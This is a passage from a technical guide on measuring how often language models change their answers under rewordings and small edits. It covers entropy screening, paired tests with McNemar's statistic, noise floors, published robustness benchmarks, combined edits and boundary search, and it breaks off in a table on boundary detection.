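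*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested entropy on 861 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Each question had about five rewordings and counted as flipped if any of them changed the answer. The model was MedGemma-4B, a medical model that reads images and text, after fine-tuning that cut the share of flipped questions from 74% to 13%. Entropy on the original question predicted which questions would flip with an AUROC of 0.823.

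AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case that flips has a higher score than a randomly chosen case that does not. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score. Here 114 questions flipped and 747 did not, which makes 85,158 pairs, and in about 82% of them the question that flipped had the higher entropy.

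A poor model can have a high AUROC. Before tuning, a second medical model, LLaVA-RAD-7B, answered yes to almost 90% of the questions and had an AUROC of 0.95. It rarely flipped, and the few flips were among its least confident answers. After tuning, its AUROC fell to 0.83. Testers should therefore report AUROC together with accuracy and the overall flip rate.

A system can also use entropy to decide which questions to leave to a person. When the tuned MedGemma answered every question, 8.6% of its answers were wrong and 12.1% flipped, apparently not counting rewordings that changed or negated the question. When it answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy (80% coverage), those figures fell to 3.3% and 5.7%. The remaining fifth, about 172 questions, must have contained about 65 of the 104 that flipped. A tester who started with that fifth would find over 60% of the flips, but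 about 39 would remain among the more confident answers.

More computation did not improve the signal much. Ten runs with random parts of the tuned weights switched off detected errors about as well as a single run. Averaging five separately tuned versions did worse, with an AUROC of 0.751 compared with 0.862 for a single run. The average did better on images from the collection that supplied the tuning data, so the comparison may differ on other data.

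### Confident errors

A model can be confident in a wrong answer and still give it after the input is edited. On the unedited French questions, 24.6% of all Gemma-3-4B's answers were wrong answers to which it assigned a probability of at least 0.8, and these made up about two-thirds of its errors. If such an answer stays the same after an edit, a paired test that only compares the two answers misses the error, so the tester also needs an answer key or another way to detect errors.

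Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose a gradient-based detector. They suspect that a model holds well-supported facts in a stable way and memorised errors in a fragile way, even when it is equally confident in both. Their method has four steps:

1. Let the model answer, and find the main name in the answer, such as a person or place.
2. Compute the gradient g of the model's loss on that name with respect to the weights in its last transformer block.
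3. Add a little random noise to the vectors that represent the question, and compute the gradient again as g′.
4. Calculate the score S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

If g = (3, 4) and noise turns it into (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the score is 0.2. If noise instead turns g into (−4, 3), the cosine is 0 and the score is 5. A high score suggests an error.

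To test the detector on confident answers, Liew and colleagues kept only questions for which five sampled answers agreed in meaning. The detector's AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones ranged from 0.698 to 0.782 across two Llama models and three question sets. The AUROC of semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, ranged from 0.584 to 0.715. The detector beat the best rival method by a large margin on one question set but by only 0.005 in the closest case.

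The theory behind the score is weaker than these results. Its main theorem assumes the gradient is zero before noise is added, which would make the score zero for every answer. The gradient also shrinks as the model becomes more confident in its answer, so the score is partly another measure of confidence. On one question set, Llama-2-7B's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 as Liew and colleagues varied the amount of noise, although they describe the method as insensitive to it, with changes of less than 2%.

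The detector needs access to the model's weights, works only for answers that contain a name, and may flag rare but correct facts. It was designed to find wrong answers, and nobody has shown that it predicts flips.

### Confident flips, closed models and long answers

Some confident answers flip too. In the French tests, 65 of Gemma-3-4B's 178 flips under the heavier edits came from outside the lowest-margin quarter. The margin estimates how close an input is to the decision boundary, but a flip also depends on how far the edit moves the input. An edit that regroups several tokens or makes a retrieval system drop a document can flip an answer even when its margin is large.

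Many closed models don't return probabilities. For these, a tester can ask the same question several times at a temperature above 0 and use the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. If seven of ten runs give one answer and three give another, the gap is 0.4. This takes more computation than a single run, and even 20 runs can't reliably distinguish an answer the model gives 99% of the time from one it gives 90% of the time. If all 20 runs agree, the true rate of other answers could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

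Inputs that produce long answers are even harder to rank, because every token has its own margin, and a near-tie between two tokens may not affect the result. Averaging the token probabilities can hide the token that matters: if 299 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.55, the average is still 0.989. The margin on the final answer isn't reliable either, because the preceding reasoning may already have settled the outcome. The spread of final results over several complete answers is a better signal, but measuring it takes many more runs. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Sadanandan and Behzadan tested long answers. They scored answer letters or a single yes or no, without written reasoning.

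### Can a model forecast its own flips?

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, asking it whether its answer would change could be an alternative, if its forecasts are accurate. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested such forecasts on 18 models in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. In the flip task, they ran a model on an original prompt and an edited one to see whether its answer changed. In a separate conversation, they showed it both prompts and asked whether its answer would differ.

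In one case, the prompt gave Grace's weight as 125 pounds and Alex's as 2 pounds less than four times that, and asked for their combined weight. The answer is 623. The edit added a note that Alex's recorded weight in the dataset was 497 pounds, one less than the calculation gives. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten, but both had forecast no change, saying they would ignore the note. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same forecast, which counted as correct because the model changed its answer in only three runs. A tester would still have to decide whether 622 is an error, since the note could be read as a correction.

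Raw accuracy can make forecasts look better than they are. If a model's answers flip in 5% of cases, always forecasting "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best constant guess and call the difference skill. A model that is right 95% of the time here has a skill of 0. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 across nine self-prediction tasks, out of a maximum of 1. That average does not measure flip forecasting alone, because two of the nine tasks ask for free text and have a baseline of zero, which makes positive skill easier to achieve.

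Some of the errors may come from unpredictable noise in the measured flips. In the 18-model comparison, Zeng and colleagues ran each prompt only once, and some of the models can't run at temperature 0 when reasoning is on.

Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward accurate self-predictions, which raised average skill in all three open-weight models they trained. Llama-3.1-8B had started at about zero and Qwen3-8B at about 0.11. The gains carried over unevenly to some types of question not used in training.

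### Predictors trained on past failures

A model does not seem to need special access to itself to make these forecasts. After training on flip rates, a Qwen model predicted Llama's flips better than Llama did, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. This suggests that a tester could train a separate model to predict another system's flips, even if that system is closed. But the predictions are far from perfect. When Zeng and colleagues had another language model write edits intended to flip the target's answer, it often misjudged their effect, so they had to run the target on each edit and send the failures back for revision.

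A tester with records of past paired tests could begin with a simple predictor, such as a logistic regression on the margin, the input length, the type of edit and the number of tokens the edit regroups. On questions left out of its training, the predictor should beat both a constant guess and a ranking by margin alone. All versions of a question have to be kept together in either the training set or the test set, or the predictor may score well only because it was trained on another version of the same question. Past failures also reflect where earlier testers looked, so a predictor trained only on them will tend to rank similar inputs highest.

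### Splitting the test budget

A tester can use the ranking without depending on it entirely by dividing the budget between risky inputs and a random sample:

1. Define the pool of inputs and the permitted edits.
2. Run each original input once and record its margin. For a closed model, use the vote gap from repeated runs if the budget allows.
3. Draw a random sample from the whole pool, including the risky inputs. A share of 30% of the budget is a reasonable start, though no published result fixes the figure.
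4. Spend the rest on the highest-risk inputs that are not already in the sample.
5. Apply the same edits to both parts, and measure the noise floor in each.
6. Estimate the pool's flip rate from the random sample alone.
7. Check what share of the flips in the random sample came from the lowest-margin quarter of the pool. If it is close to 25%, the ranking isn't working and more of the budget should go to random inputs.

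Suppose the inputs in a pool of 10,000 flip at the same rates as they did for Qwen3-32B in the French tests, 10.9% in the lowest-margin quarter and 0.25% elsewhere. The pool's true flip rate is then 2.9%. The expected results from 1,000 tests are as follows.

| Plan | Flips found | Flips divided by tests |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 29 | 2.9% |
| All from the lowest-margin quarter | 109 | 10.9% |
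| 700 from that quarter, 300 random | 85 | 8.5% |

The mixed plan finds nearly three times as many flips as random testing. The tester still needs the plan's random part to estimate the pool's flip rate fairly and to notice if the ranking stops working after a model update. The random part gives about 9 flips in 300 tests, or 3%, while dividing all the plan's flips by all its tests would give a rate nearly three times too high.

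The random part is also the only part of this plan that can find confident flips, but 300 tests are too few to do so reliably. About 225 of them would fall outside the lowest-margin quarter, and those would have only a 43% chance of including a flip. If a confident flip would be harmful, as in a medical system, the tester should add a random sample of high-margin inputs. In this example, 1,000 such tests would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one flip.

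## Changing one thing at a time and counting the flips

A ranking tells a tester which inputs to try first. To measure what a particular edit does, the tester runs each input with and without the edit and compares the results item by item. This paired test has six steps:

1. Write down how the output should respond to the edit.
2. Generate the edited inputs.
3. Check that each edit keeps or alters the meaning as intended.
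4. Run the unedited inputs twice to measure the noise floor.
5. Run the edited inputs under the same conditions.
6. Count the flips in each direction and compare them with the noise floor.

### Writing the relation

Software testers call the rule in the first step a metamorphic relation. It specifies how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, so a tester can often use it without knowing the right answer to either. Renaming a character in an arithmetic problem should not change the answer, while replacing "maximum" with "minimum" in a programming task should. When the answer should change, the tester should also write down the new right answer if possible, because a changed answer can still be wrong.

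In an early test of a self-driving system in 2019, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun studied the software in Baidu's Apollo that detects obstacles by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. They checked a simple relation, that extra points outside the driving area should not make an obstacle on the road disappear. They added 10 random points to frames that normally held more than 100,000. In 27 of 1,000 tests, the software missed an obstacle.

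They then cut each failing change down to the smallest part that still caused the failure. They reported in a letter to Communications of the ACM that a single point was enough in 24 of the 27 cases and two points in the other three. If every random point has the same independent chance of causing a failure by itself, that chance is about 1 in 400. Testers can shrink text edits the same way, undoing one part at a time until the flip disappears.

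### Checking that an edit does what it should

A script can rename characters reliably, but rewording usually requires a language model, which may change the meaning by accident. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to reword questions and put each version through three filters. The first dropped versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two questions asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model checked that each question implied the other. People also judged whether the questions in about 1,250 pairs asked the same thing, and reached 92% to 98% agreement, depending on the question set.

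Even a small error rate matters when a tester uses several rewordings of each question. If 4% of rewordings change the meaning and each question has five, about 18% of questions have at least one faulty rewording. The tester should read the flipped pairs in particular, since faulty rewordings are likely to be more common among them.

How rejected edits are handled also affects the count. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) retried a failed rewording up to three times, then used the original question in its place. This keeps the number of items fixed but lowers the measured flip rate, because a pair of identical questions can flip only through noise. It is better to drop those pairs and report how many there were.

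### Counting in both directions

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 questions before and after an edit that should not change the answer.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong before the edit | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls by one percentage point, from 80% to 79%, but 110 results have changed. McNemar's test checks whether the net loss could be chance. It ignores the 890 items whose result stayed the same, since they say nothing about the direction of change. If the edit did no net harm, each of the 110 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With b changes from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the test statistic is

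(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 50)² / 110 = 0.91

Values above 3.84 occur by chance about 5% of the time. A value of 0.91 or more occurs about 34% of the time, so there is no significant net loss. With 110 changes, the split would have to be at least 66 to 44 to be significant at the 5% level. A tester who tries 20 harmless edits should expect about one to appear significant by chance, and can allow for this by dividing the 5% by 20.

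McNemar's test does not show whether 110 changes is a large number. That depends on the noise floor.

### Measuring the noise floor

The tester measures the noise floor by running the unedited questions a second time with the same settings. Even at temperature 0, the floor may not be zero, because of the batching and rounding effects described earlier. The tester should therefore mix the edited and unedited questions in the same queue, so that both run under the same server load.

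Suppose 30 of the 1,000 results change on the rerun. The edit then produced 80 more changes than the rerun, an excess of 8 percentage points. Both comparisons use the same items, so McNemar's test applies again, this time to whether each item changed. If 12 items changed both after the edit and on the rerun, 98 changed only after the edit and 18 only on the rerun. The statistic is (98 − 18)² / 116, or about 55, far larger than chance would plausibly produce. The 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about 5.9 to 10.1 percentage points.

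One rerun is not enough for items that the model gets right about half the time. If the chance of a right answer is p before the edit and q after it, the two results differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

When p is 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever q is. Even if an edit made the model answer such a question correctly every time, the number of changed results would still match the noise floor. For these items, the tester should run each version ten times or more and compare the shares of correct answers.

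A count of right and wrong results also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. These are flips too, and they matter if users act on the answer, so the tester should record each answer as well as its score.

### From formatting tests to current benchmarks

Researchers first measured prompt sensitivity mainly by changing a prompt's format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews this work and cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues, who changed only separators, capitals and spacing and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. That figure compares the best format with the worst, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of a typical format change. Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated more than 6.5 million cases on 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that rewording prompts changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

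In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied a wider set of edits to eight existing benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy losses, in percentage points, on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each type of edit, they took the edit that lowered accuracy most on each benchmark, then averaged those losses.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level edits | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or new lines | Added context, such as a persona | Rewording |
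|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Choosing the most harmful edit in each group tends to overstate the loss, because the edit that scores worst may do so partly by chance. The low figures for rewording may understate the harm, because GPT-4o wrote the new versions and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. In 99.8% of the cases that people or a model judged, the edit had kept all crucial information.

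A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure includes swaps between closely matched models, some of which would probably occur on a rerun. Padding with quotation marks or new lines changed the order most, with an average rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

Romanou and colleagues also divided the variation in results into two parts. If p_i is the share of the versions of question i that a model answers correctly, then

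total variance = variance of p_i between questions + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large when a model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total. It was about 50% for most of the open-weight models and more than 25% for the commercial ones.

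A brittleness score can be high even when few questions are unstable. Suppose a model always answers 95% of the questions correctly and answers the rest correctly in half of their versions. The second term is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 and the total is 0.975 × 0.025 = 0.0244, so the score is 51% even though the wording affects only one question in twenty. The score also includes the noise floor. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and describe the second term as an upper bound on the effect of the edits.

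### Names, number formats and rewordings

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made much narrower changes to 677 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They changed the characters' names in 341 problems and the number format in the other 336, for example writing "5 dollars" for "$5". They ran three models at temperature 0 and counted only answers that went from right to wrong, as a share of all pairs.

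| Model | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are surprisingly high. Mistral-7B answered 212 of the 336 number problems correctly before the change and wrongly after it, so its accuracy on the changed versions can't have been above 37%. Without the number of flips from wrong to right, nobody can calculate the net loss or run McNemar's test. A tester who sees such rates should first check whether the scoring script can read an answer such as "18 dollars".

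Han and colleagues also looked for the source of the flips inside the models. For 60 flipped problems per model, they went to the point where the two versions diverged and replaced the internal state with the one from the original run, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer for 43 problems in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Similar flip rates can therefore have different internal causes, and a repair that works on one model may fail on another.

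Faghih and colleagues studied how rewording affects 13 models' free-form answers to 2,781 questions from four sets. For each question, they compared the most common result across all its wordings with the result for the original wording. The table gives some of their findings.

| Model and question set | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Original result differs from the most common one | At least two wordings give different results |
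|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (obscure facts) | +0.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.0 | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | −1.9 | 4.1% | 16.5% |

As in the worked example, gains and losses mostly cancel. Some changes in the two factual sets involve refusals to answer, which Faghih and colleagues scored separately from right and wrong answers. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-1.7B's result on the original wording differed from its most common result for 21.8% of questions. It was correct on 1.1% of questions with the original wording and 0.6% by most common result, so at least 20 of those 21.8 percentage points must be switches between a wrong answer and a refusal.

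They also compared the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording with the share it answers correctly in at least one. This gap grows with the number of wordings even if errors are random. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently for each wording, answers every wording correctly for 59% of questions with five wordings and 35% with ten. The gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports the number of wordings.

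### When the answer should change

All these experiments use edits that should leave the answer alone, so a model that ignored its input would pass every one of them.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews. They had a language model swap one decisive word at a time, such as "max" for "min", up to ten times per problem. Six models then wrote programs for the changed problems, and the researchers ran them on the tests for the original problems. About 46% still passed, which suggests the models had solved the familiar problem instead of the changed one. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as having adapted.

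That figure is probably too high, because a program that fails the old tests may simply be broken. The models failed on about 8% to 15% of the unchanged problems. If such errors were equally common after the swap, only about 39% to 46% of programs responded to the new word. To tell broken programs from those that followed the edit, a tester should write a second set of tests for the changed problem. A program that passes only the new tests has followed the edit, one that passes only the old tests has ignored it, and one that fails both is wrong for some other reason.

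The function's name was a strong cue. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced a descriptive name with the neutral "solved", the share of programs that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. A tester who changes the decisive word should also remove or update such cues, or the prompt will be contradictory and the right response unclear.

A model can also look robust because it remembers a problem or guesses it from part of the text. This probably explains why 85% of programs still passed the original tests after the researchers deleted most of the words in the problem but left the function names intact. Remembering or guessing may also partly explain a low flip rate on a well-known benchmark, so private or newly written questions make a better test.

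### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Some researchers object that many measured flips are scoring errors. If option B is "frogs" and the model writes "The answer is frogs", a script that checks only for "B" may mark the correct answer wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rule-based scoring often fails when an answer is not in the expected format. It tests each model with 12 prompt templates and uses a second language model to judge whether each response matches the correct answer in meaning.

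The best evidence for the objection concerns a different kind of scoring. Many benchmarks take the option whose text the model gives the highest probability, instead of having the model write an answer. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained English and Spanish models on the same text, translated by a language model, so both should have learned the same facts. With this scoring, at 1 billion parameters, the English model scored 71.6% on a set of easy science questions and the Spanish one 66.3%. When the models wrote their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

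Janeiro and colleagues attribute the gap to the wording of the options. Their remedy, ParaEval, rewords every option five ways and scores each option by its most probable version. This brought the gaps between matched models below one percentage point. The wrong options have to be reworded too, because rewording only the right one raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, and rewording only the wrong ones lowered it by about 12 or 13. Probability scoring can therefore create false differences between models, but this does not explain why a model writes a different answer when the question changes and the options stay the same.

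Such flips persist under careful scoring. Navarro Carranza reworded only the questions, required a single-letter answer in a fixed format, and rejected stray capitals that a simpler script might read as an answer. Accuracy still fell by 6 to 10 percentage points for two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 science questions, though some of the rewordings changed the meaning. Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer and still found conflicting results for 15% of GPT-4.1's arithmetic questions.

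*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) broke down a model's score for the right answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question. After a trivial change to the template, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers", 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed sign or at least doubled or halved in size, even when the final answer stayed the same. An answer-reading script cannot cause these shifts, because the study did not use written answers. The shifts show that the model is sensitive to format, but they are not themselves errors, so they don't measure how often a format change leads to a wrong answer.

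Scoring errors therefore account for some flips but not all, and the share will vary between test set-ups. Using a language model as the judge does not eliminate scoring errors. Janeiro and colleagues cite evidence that such judges favour long answers and certain styles, and can score the same answer differently on a second run. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark for judges' sensitivity to the wording of their instructions.

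A tester can measure the share by reading the flips. If 35 of the 110 changes in the worked example are answers the script misread, 75 remain. The tester then has to correct the rerun the same way before comparing the two counts. Reading a sample of the unchanged pairs also helps, because a script that marks every answer as wrong will hide real flips.

### Which models flip less

Larger models usually flip less. In the Qwen3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that the original result differed from the most common one on 17.7% of GSM8K questions for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 4.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Romanou and colleagues found a less regular pattern, with the four losses averaging 4.6 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 6.6 for Qwen3-8B and 3.6 for Qwen3-32B.

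Some earlier results conflict with this. Sadrieh cites work by Cao and colleagues in which the spread of scores across prompts rose slightly from the 7-billion to the 70-billion version of Llama 2. This may partly reflect how the spread is measured, since a weak model's scores can look steady simply because it has few right answers to lose.

Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models and found that models were less sensitive when they were larger, had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, or received worked examples in the prompt. Models that use all their weights for every token were generally less sensitive than mixtures of experts. This would fit with the routing jumps described earlier, but the study did not test whether routing was the cause. It used the internal measure described above, so these traits may not reduce flips to the same degree. Romanou and colleagues report that padding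 caused losses of up to 27% even when prompts contained worked examples.

Written reasoning helps a little. It made the Qwen3 models more accurate and more consistent. In Claude Opus 4.5, it raised accuracy but cut the average loss from typos, deleted words and extra spaces only from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points. In Ismailov and Asanova's tests, the reasoning versions were no more likely than the standard ones to change their answers when a swapped word changed the meaning.

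Developers can also train models to respond consistently across wordings. Sadrieh found that the best template usually differs from one question to the next, so a tester can't pick one safe wording for every question. This interaction between template and question accounted for 54% of the variation in results for individual questions. When a model trains on many wordings at once, some of the updates to its weights cancel out. Sadrieh's methods resolve those conflicts and nearly halved the variation in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

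Newer versions have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the newest models in these benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its performance drops may be smaller in normal use. The flips that Zeng and colleagues saw in GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came from edits meant to change answers, so they don't show how often ordinary typos or rewordings cause flips. A tester who uses a current frontier model has to measure that rate.

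### Several changes at once

Real inputs often differ in several ways at once. A message may contain typos, odd spacing and unusual wording, and a system that handles each alone may fail when they occur together. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to Qwen3-8B on one benchmark, some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single edit. The order of the edits also mattered.

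The number of combinations grows quickly. With three kinds of change and six levels of each, including "none", there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. One is the unchanged input, 15 involve one change, 75 involve two and 125 involve all three. If the order in which the changes are applied also matters, the total is 916.

A covering array reduces the work by testing only enough combinations to include every pair of levels from any two changes. For three changes with six levels each, numbered 0 to 5, 36 tests are enough. The tester uses every pair of levels for the first two changes and sets the third to their sum, subtracting 6 if the sum is 6 or more. These tests can reveal failures that depend on two changes, but they do not estimate the system's accuracy on the 180 combinations left out.

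*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy under combined changes from simpler tests. If the changes act independently, it multiplies the accuracies measured under each one. A system that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs under three separate changes should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% when all three occur. To check for independence, the tester measures accuracy under the first two changes together and compares it with the predicted 72%. If the system gets 650 of 1,000 inputs right, the result is about five standard errors below the prediction, so the two changes probably make each other worse.

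The multiplication needs a correction when the system makes errors on unchanged inputs. Suppose it is right on 90% of inputs and neither of two changes has any effect. Multiplying the two accuracies counts the same errors twice and gives 81%, when the true figure is still 90%. The correction is to divide each accuracy by the original accuracy, multiply the ratios together, and multiply the result by the original accuracy.

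Independence can also fail because the same inputs are fragile under both changes. Suppose one change makes 10% of inputs fail, another makes 20% fail, and the combination breaks exactly the inputs that at least one of them breaks alone. Combined accuracy is then 80% if the first group lies entirely inside the second, and 70% if the groups do not overlap. A measured accuracy below 70% shows that some inputs fail only under the combination, so testing each change separately could not have found them.

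Because independence often fails, TestifAI learns the pattern from data:

1. Run all the tests with no change, one change or two changes. Stop each test early once its accuracy settles.
2. Record the level of each change and whether the system was right.
3. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the chance of a right answer from the levels.
4. Use it to estimate accuracy for combinations of three or more changes.

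Arif and colleagues tried this on four image tasks and one text task, in which a small language model judged whether two questions meant the same. The error in average accuracy was below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the system than testing every combination. More than 90% of the estimates for individual combinations were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. That share overstates how well the method predicts new combinations, because 91 of the 216 combinations had supplied the training data. The error in average accuracy reached 10.9 points in the region where all three changes were at level 3 or above, which contained no training data.

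A random forest can miss cliffs because it predicts by averaging results it has already seen, so it cannot predict an accuracy lower than the lowest in its training data. If a system holds up under every pair of changes and collapses only when three occur together, the forest will miss the collapse. A tester should therefore run some of the most severe combinations directly, especially those that users are likely to meet.

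## Searching for the point where behaviour changes

A fixed list of edits can reveal only the flips in behaviour caused by edits its author thought to try. A search uses the result of each test to choose the next one, so it can find flips that nobody anticipated. A tester who has the model's weights can use its gradient to guide the search. Otherwise, the tester has to rely on passes, failures and any scores the system returns.

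### Following the gradient

Projected gradient search looks for a flip within a fixed limit on how much each input number may change. It suits classifiers with continuous inputs, such as images:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at that point.
3. Move every input number by a small fixed step in the direction that lowers the margin.
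4. If a number has moved past the limit, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Run the model. Stop if the output has flipped, and otherwise return to step 2.
6. After a set number of steps, begin again from a new random point.

The search takes many small steps because the gradient changes as the input moves. Suppose two input numbers may each change by up to 0.3, and changing them by a and b gives a margin of

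m = 0.1 − 0.2a + 0.1b − 4ab

The gradient at the original input indicates that raising a and lowering b should reduce the margin, but a single step of 0.3 in that direction increases it to 0.37. With steps of 0.02, the search starts in the same direction, but after two steps the slope for b reverses and the search starts raising b. On the tenth step it reaches a = 0.20 and b = 0.12, where the margin is −0.024 and the output has flipped.

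With steps of 0.1, the same search moves to a = 0.1 and b = −0.1, returns to the original input, and repeats this loop forever without finding a flip. If it starts from a = 0.1 and b = 0.1 instead, it finds a flip in one step.

A minimum-distance search looks for the smallest change that causes a flip, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. A common version moves by the first-order distance used for ranking inputs, recalculates that distance at the new point, and moves again. For the earlier example in which the margin along one direction was 1 − t − 10t², the successive distance estimates are 1, 0.52, 0.33, 0.274 and 0.270, and the last is correct to three decimal places. In many dimensions the direction also changes at each step, so the search may settle on a nearby part of the boundary that is not the closest.

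If a search finds a flip at distance r from the original input, the boundary is at most r away. A failed search doesn't establish a minimum distance, because the step size or starting point may have kept it from reaching a flip well within the search limit. A search that follows gradients may not move at all if the system hides them, for example by rounding its input.

A tester can expose a broken search by raising the limit on input changes until a flip must exist, for example by letting every pixel take any value. If the search still finds no flip, the search is faulty. Passing this check makes the search more credible, but a later failure to find a flip at a small limit still doesn't prove that none exists.

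### Bisection between a pass and a failure

Without gradients, a tester can search for the change by bisection, starting from one input that passes and one that fails. Bisection tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half with one passing and one failing end, and repeats. Each test halves the gap, so ten tests narrow an interval of length 1 to 1/1,024. The two inputs that remain, one passing and one failing, are called a boundary pair.

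If behaviour changes at more than one point, bisection finds only one of them. Suppose a system fails between 0.3 and 0.4 and again above 0.8. Starting from a pass at 0 and a failure at 1, bisection tests 0.5 and 0.75, which both pass, and then closes in on 0.8 without testing anything between 0.3 and 0.4. A few extra tests at evenly spaced points reduce the risk of missing such a region.

Bisection also assumes that the system gives the same result each time. If an input passes in 70% of runs, a single run has a 30% chance of sending the search into the wrong half, and the search never returns to the half it discarded. Taking the majority of 15 runs reduces that chance to 5%. Closer to the boundary, the pass rate approaches 50%, and even 15 runs can't reliably show whether the input passes more often than it fails. The tester should then report an interval instead of a point.

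Two texts have no numerical midpoint, so a tester can instead bisect the list of edits that turns one into the other. Suppose two versions of a letter differ by 16 edits and a system handles only one version correctly. The tester applies the first eight edits, checks whether the result has changed, and keeps halving the range that contains the change. Four runs identify an edit at which the result changes. That edit may have this effect only in combination with earlier ones, so the tester should also try it alone.

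### Following the boundary outwards

Once a tester has found one point on the boundary, finding nearby points takes fewer runs. Suppose a simulated car brakes as soon as it detects a pedestrian, and the tester wants to know, for each speed, the shortest detection distance that avoids a collision. In this simulation, that distance is the square of the speed divided by 16, which the tester doesn't know.

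At 12 metres per second, nine runs of bisection between 0 and 40 metres place the boundary at 9.0 metres, to within 0.1 metres. Nine more runs at 13 metres per second place it at about 10.6 metres. Extending the line through these two points predicts a boundary of 12.2 metres at 14 metres per second. The tester tries 12.1 metres, which fails, then 12.3 metres, which passes, and then 12.2 metres, which fails. These three runs place the boundary between 12.2 and 12.3 metres.

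Following the boundary works as long as it bends gently and stays in one piece. This method misses any separate region of failures, so the tester also needs new starting points. More input variables also mean more directions in which to follow the boundary.

### Boundaries in ordinary programs

Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022) built a search around the slope quotient in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*. Their tool, AutoBVA, needs neither the program's code nor its specification. One of their examples is a widely copied function that turns a number of bytes into readable text. They measured the distance between two outputs as the difference in their length.

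| Inputs | Outputs | Slope quotient |
|---|---|---|
| 99,948 and 99,949 | 99.9 kB and 99.9 kB | 0 |
| 99,949 and 99,951 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 0.5 |
| 99,949 and 99,950 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 |
| 999,949,999 and 999,950,000 | 999.9 MB and 1.0 GB | 2 |

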